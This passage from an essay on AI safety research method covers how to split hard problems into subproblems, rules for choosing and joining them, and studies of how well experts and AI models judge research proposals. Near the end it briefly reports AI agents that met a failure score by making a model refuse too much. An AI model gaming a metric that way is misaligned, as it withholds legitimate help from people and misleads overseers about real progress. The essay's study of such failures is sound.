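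To get a fairer sample, someone could take an old list of subproblems and trace what happened to every item, including the forgotten ones. The four subproblems in "Embedded Agency" would be a start, though a small one. The failed attempts to join logical induction with updateless choice are also useful, because researchers described many of them before anyone knew how the research would turn out.

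### Insight may arrive too late

Even if all the premises are true, the work could be useless if the joint solution arrives after people need it. The conclusion has to be about the chance of finding a joint solution in time, which may be much smaller than the chance of ever finding one.

Joining two partial solutions took Garrabrant about nine months and cryptographers about ten years. Suppose, in the earlier model, that researchers who solve both parts have a 2% chance of joining them in each year left before the deadline. With three years left for joining, *q* is about 6%, below the threshold of 8%, and with five years left it is nearly 10%. If a direct attack still has a 2% chance of succeeding by the deadline, a team that expects to have only three years for joining should attack directly from the start, and a team that expects five should divide the problem. Two groups can work on the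 parts at the same time, but joining can't start until both parts are solved, so a delay on either part can leave less time for it.

Better tools might shorten the wait, and the defence of act-based agents on Arbital uses this as a reason to postpone any problem that learning or cleverer algorithms might solve later, and to work now on whatever they can't. Yudkowsky was less willing to wait, and would answer someone who expected greater predictive power to fix the faults of simple systems, "Even if you're right, I'm not sure the world doesn't end before then."

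AI agents can already try many fixes for a measurable failure within days, so some kinds of joining may now go much faster than they did for Garrabrant or Gentry. But those agents could use a score to check whether each attempt was an improvement. Garrabrant's decisive step was seeing that two conditions were special cases of a third, and it is hard to say what score would have helped an agent see that.

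A deadline reduces the value of partial solutions much less when people can use them straight away. Paillier's scheme was enough for counting encrypted votes long before Gentry's arrived. A good defence against prompt injection would protect people this year, even if nobody ever combined it with a fix for social bias.

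## Choosing which subproblem to work on

Researchers have to choose a subproblem before they know whether its solution will be useful immediately, lead to a joint solution years later, or never be useful. Many call the skill of choosing well "research taste". GreaterWrong's *Research Taste*, an index of posts on the subject, defines it as "the intuition that guides researchers towards productive lines of inquiry". *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) also includes skill at designing experiments and interpreting the results. When researchers divide a problem, the most important part of research taste is picking problems and approaches before the results are in.

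Taste is hard to check if it is only an intuition. One success could come from good taste or from luck, and on a hard problem a second success may take ten years. It is much easier to check whether a researcher followed a rule.

### Advice from two mathematicians

In a 1986 talk, *You and Your Research*, Richard Hamming recalled asking chemists at Bell Labs what the important problems in their field were, and later why they weren't working on them. He considered a problem important only if someone had a reasonable way to attack it, so he excluded time travel and antigravity, even though they would change the world.

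Subproblems are appealing partly because researchers can work on them before anyone knows how to solve the larger problem. In 2014 nobody knew how to build a good reasoner under logical uncertainty, but Garrabrant's group could at least try to pass the Benford test. However, a researcher who picks only problems with an obvious approach risks solving only the easy parts.

In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, Terence Tao described a way to attack a difficult problem. If ten things make it difficult, he suggests changing the problem so that nine of them disappear, then solving what is left. The solver does the same for each of the other difficulties, then combines the solutions a few at a time in a separate stage. The advice suits mathematics, where one can often assume a difficulty away. Soares and colleagues did this when they assumed that programmers could already specify a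 safe shutdown. It is harder to remove a language model's ability to deceive while leaving everything else unchanged.

### Six working rules

Together with the cases from logic, mathematics and cryptography, this advice suggests six rules that a colleague could check:

1. Drop one condition and solve the rest.
2. Describe all the solutions to a condition instead of finding just one.
3. Prefer a condition that no trick can meet, and strengthen it if a trick succeeds.
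4. Try pairs of conditions early.
5. If joining fails repeatedly, look for an impossibility proof.
6. Ask what would still be useful if the division proved wrong.

Polya advises dropping a condition to see how much freedom the others leave. This can mislead when the dropped condition contains most of the difficulty. Utility indifference met every condition for a shutdown button except the one about helpers and successors, which is still hard to meet more than ten years later.

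Polya's pattern of two loci and Garrabrant's list of gamblers are also sources for the idea of describing whole solution sets. Complete descriptions of two solution sets show where the conditions overlap, which one example from each set rarely does. But even a complete description may not settle the question, as with the remainders that solve Selmer's cubic.

The third rule comes from the Benford test, which needed a general version because hard-coding 0.301 was enough to pass the simplest one. But a condition can also be made too strong. Two parties with no shared setup can't meet the universally composable definition of a commitment, so anyone who accepted only that definition would have given up on commitments that work when used alone.

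Tao's merging stage is a good reason to try combining pairs of solutions early, because a conflict is easier to fix before people have built on both. But every pair can be compatible even when the whole set is not. For example, a number can meet any two of the conditions "divisible by 4", "divisible by 6" and "not divisible by 12", but not all three. The number of combinations to check also grows quickly, since ten conditions make 45 pairs and 120 triples.

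An impossibility proof can save years of searching, or show which step to change, as Demski's theorem about trolls did for Eisenstat. The risk is concluding more than the proof establishes, as Rivest and colleagues did when they ruled out comparing encrypted numbers, which Gentry's scheme later allowed.

The last rule protects against dividing the problem badly, as does the advice in *The Plan* to look for subproblems that block many different plans. The rule's weakness is that people can't foresee most uses of a result, such as the one Eisenstat found for the Demski prior.

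All six rules come largely from projects that eventually worked, so they have the same selection problem as the success stories.

### An invented example

Suppose a hospital wants an AI assistant that reads its patient records and tells doctors what percentage of the patients on a given medicine had a rash. Some records may be mistaken or forged. A researcher with six months for the project writes down three conditions:

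- **Accuracy:** the answer is within 5 percentage points of the share in the records.
- **Resistance:** changing one record moves the answer by at most 1 point.
- **Coverage:** the assistant answers for every medicine, including rarely used ones.

The researcher starts by dropping accuracy. An assistant that always answers "50%" then meets the other two conditions, since no record affects its answer. This trick takes a minute to find and shows that resistance is worthless without some accuracy. The researcher therefore puts accuracy back and drops coverage instead.

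For a medicine with 1,000 patients, the assistant can report the share itself, because changing one record moves it by only 0.1 percentage points. This is a partial solution, but only a single example. The researcher writes down that every solution must be a method whose answer stays within 5 percentage points of the share and moves by at most 1 point when one record changes.

In the second week, the researcher brings coverage back by trying a medicine with 40 patients. One record now changes the share by 2.5 percentage points. The researcher tries pulling every answer towards the middle by taking nine-tenths of the share and adding 5 points. This keeps the error within 5 points, but one record still changes the answer by 2.25 points. Two other ideas also fail.

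After these failures, the researcher looks for a proof that the task is impossible and finds a short one. The answer must be at most 5% if nobody in the 40 records had a rash, and at least 95% if everybody did. Changing the records one at a time from the first case to the second must therefore raise the answer by at least 90 points, but 40 changes can raise it by only 40. The same argument rules out every method for any medicine with fewer than 90 patients. With 90 or more, the nine-tenths formula meets both the accuracy and resistance requirements, so the researcher knows that 90 is the minimum number of patients for which both can be met.

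The researcher stops after six weeks, with most of the time left. Someone at the hospital now has to decide what to give up. Allowing errors of up to 20 points would lower the minimum to 60 patients, and allowing one record to move the answer by 2 points would lower it to 45. Or the assistant could decline to answer questions about rare medicines. If the hospital replaces the assistant with a statistician, the proof will still be useful, because the limit applies to any method of answering from the records.

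The proof made it easy to stop, but most projects have nothing so clear. Without it, the researcher would have needed to set a limit in advance, perhaps three more ideas or two more months. Such a limit will sometimes end a project just before it works, but it is probably still better than deciding later, when someone who has spent five months has a strong reason to spend a sixth.

### How well experts judge proposals

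Even with rules, two researchers can disagree about which subproblem is more promising. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) measured how often experienced AI safety researchers agree on such judgments and whether AI models share their preferences.

Baig and colleagues began with 93 proposals that researchers had written for a fellowship programme at Anthropic. For each proposal, Claude Opus 4.6 generated questions that might have prompted it. The team added some questions of their own and discarded poor ones, which left 45. The model then wrote three new proposals for each question.

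Ten researchers with between six months and four years of experience in AI safety judged the new proposals, four to each question. They first worked alone, giving every proposal an overall score from 1 to 5 and rating their confidence as weak, medium or strong. Then they discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

Two proposals became a test item if one researcher was strongly confident in both judgements after the discussion and had scored the proposals at least two points apart. That researcher's preference became the correct answer. This produced 166 pairs, but one proposal appeared in 40 of them, so Baig and colleagues limited each proposal to ten pairs, which left 92.

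To estimate how well a human expert would do, they compared these answers with scores from researchers who had read the same proposals but hadn't taken part in the same discussion. Excluding ties, the scores agreed with the answers 77% of the time. The best AI model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the answers 60% of the time, and the other models ranged from about 41% to the mid-50s. With 92 pairs, a model that guessed would usually score between 40% and 60%, so Fable 5 was only narrowly better than chance. The real uncertainty is larger than that range suggests because many pairs share a proposal.

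On the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, Fable 5 agreed with the experts 69% of the time. Baig and colleagues think future models could close the gap.

Some of the models' trouble came from how they read the proposals. Swapping the order of two proposals changed some models' stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered its question, despite instructions not to focus on this. When Baig and colleagues hid the question, accuracy rose by 17 points on the 18 pairs where both proposals answered the same question. Fixing these faults might not improve the models' judgement of research.

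Before the discussions, researchers who had judged the same proposals agreed on which was better only 53% of the time, which is close to chance. Discussion alone didn't help, since agreement with researchers outside the pair was 49% afterwards. Agreement reached 68% only among judgements that people made with strong confidence after a discussion, and 77% when the scores also had to differ by a large amount. For two ordinary proposals, one expert's preference is therefore a poor predictor of another's.

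Recordings of the discussions show some of the reasons researchers disagreed. In 17% of disagreements, one researcher had misread the proposal, and in 9% one didn't know about earlier work, both of which are easy to correct. But 23% came from different expectations about the facts, such as how well a technique would generalise, and 21% from giving different weights to importance, tractability and novelty. More careful reading won't settle whether a technique will generalise, because that is often what the research is meant to find out.

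Nobody carried out the proposals, so TASTE measures agreement with experts but doesn't show whether the experts were right. It also concerns experimental work. The original proposals were for four-month projects by one or two people, which is very different from inventing a criterion for logical uncertainty. An odd idea that only one researcher could see the point of would do badly on a test like this, even if it later proved useful.

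*IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gave six models the literature up to 2025 and compared more than 90,000 of their proposals with work that researchers published in 2026. The proposals matched the human work in broad direction but far less closely in concrete approach. This method avoids relying on a few experts' opinions, but it rewards resemblance to published work, so a model with better ideas than the whole field would get a low score.

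### When solving is cheap and choosing is not

AI models do much better when someone else has chosen the problem. Sherburn gave models eight open-ended AI research tasks. Each model designed experiments and drew conclusions from the results, while the same separate coding agent ran the experiments for every model. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, matched the scores of the best human attempts with less than half as much computing. That estimate is rough, ranging from 1.15 to 4.37 times as efficient. Each run cost about a thirtieth as much as a human expert's. Chen and colleagues found a similar advantage on alignment failures that people already knew how to measure.

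The same gap appears outside AI research. *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) compared models with the published work of a leading political scientist. The newest models designed better studies but mostly failed to pick better questions.

frmsaul (2026), in *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench*, proposes dividing the labour along this line. AI would take the tasks with a numerical result that anyone can verify, and people would decide which numbers are worth improving. People would also keep the questions that are hard to put a number on, such as whether a safety technique will keep working on smarter models. Joining partial solutions seems to belong with these for now, unless the joint solution also has a score.

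AI that makes subproblems easy to solve also changes the threshold in the earlier model, where dividing a problem beat a direct attack if the two partial solutions had more than an 8% chance of leading to a joint one. If AI can solve both parts almost every time, the threshold falls to about 2%. But the same AI may also be better at direct attacks. If it raises their chance of success from 2% to 30%, the threshold rises to 30%.

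Researchers could also ask for many solutions to each condition. Ten solutions to each of two conditions make 100 pairs, and if each pair had an independent 1% chance of fitting together, at least one pair would fit with 63% probability. But the chances are unlikely to be independent, because if all ten solutions to a condition use the same idea, they will probably fail for the same reason. If no solution can meet both conditions, every pair will fail. Trying 100 pairs also requires a quick way to tell whether a pair works. A developer combining two fixes for a language model can run benchmarks, but nobody has a benchmark for an updateless agent that learns.

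Many solutions that took little effort could also teach people less than a few that took a lot. Whether finding the number 8 helps someone find 12 depends on how they found 8, and a researcher who receives a finished answer from an AI may never learn how it was reached. It would be sensible to ask the AI for solutions that work in different ways, for its failed attempts, and, better still, for a description of the whole solution set.

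Some of the working rules become more important when AI agents do the research. An agent that tries hundreds of methods against a score is likely to find any trick the score allows, as the agents did when they reduced ten failures by making a model refuse too much. Writing a condition that excludes tricks therefore takes a larger share of the effort. Other rules become easier to follow because AI models can now prove difficult theorems. After the first failed attempt to join the solutions, a researcher with exact conditions could ask for an impossibility proof instead of waiting for several failures.

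Being able to solve subproblems quickly may also help researchers choose between them. When two researchers disagree about which of two subproblems is more promising, they have little reason to trust either opinion, since the experts in TASTE seldom agreed at first. If an AI can attempt both subproblems within a week, the researchers can compare the results. Comparing results won't work for a subproblem whose value appears only when somebody combines it with another, so researchers still have to rely on judgement there.
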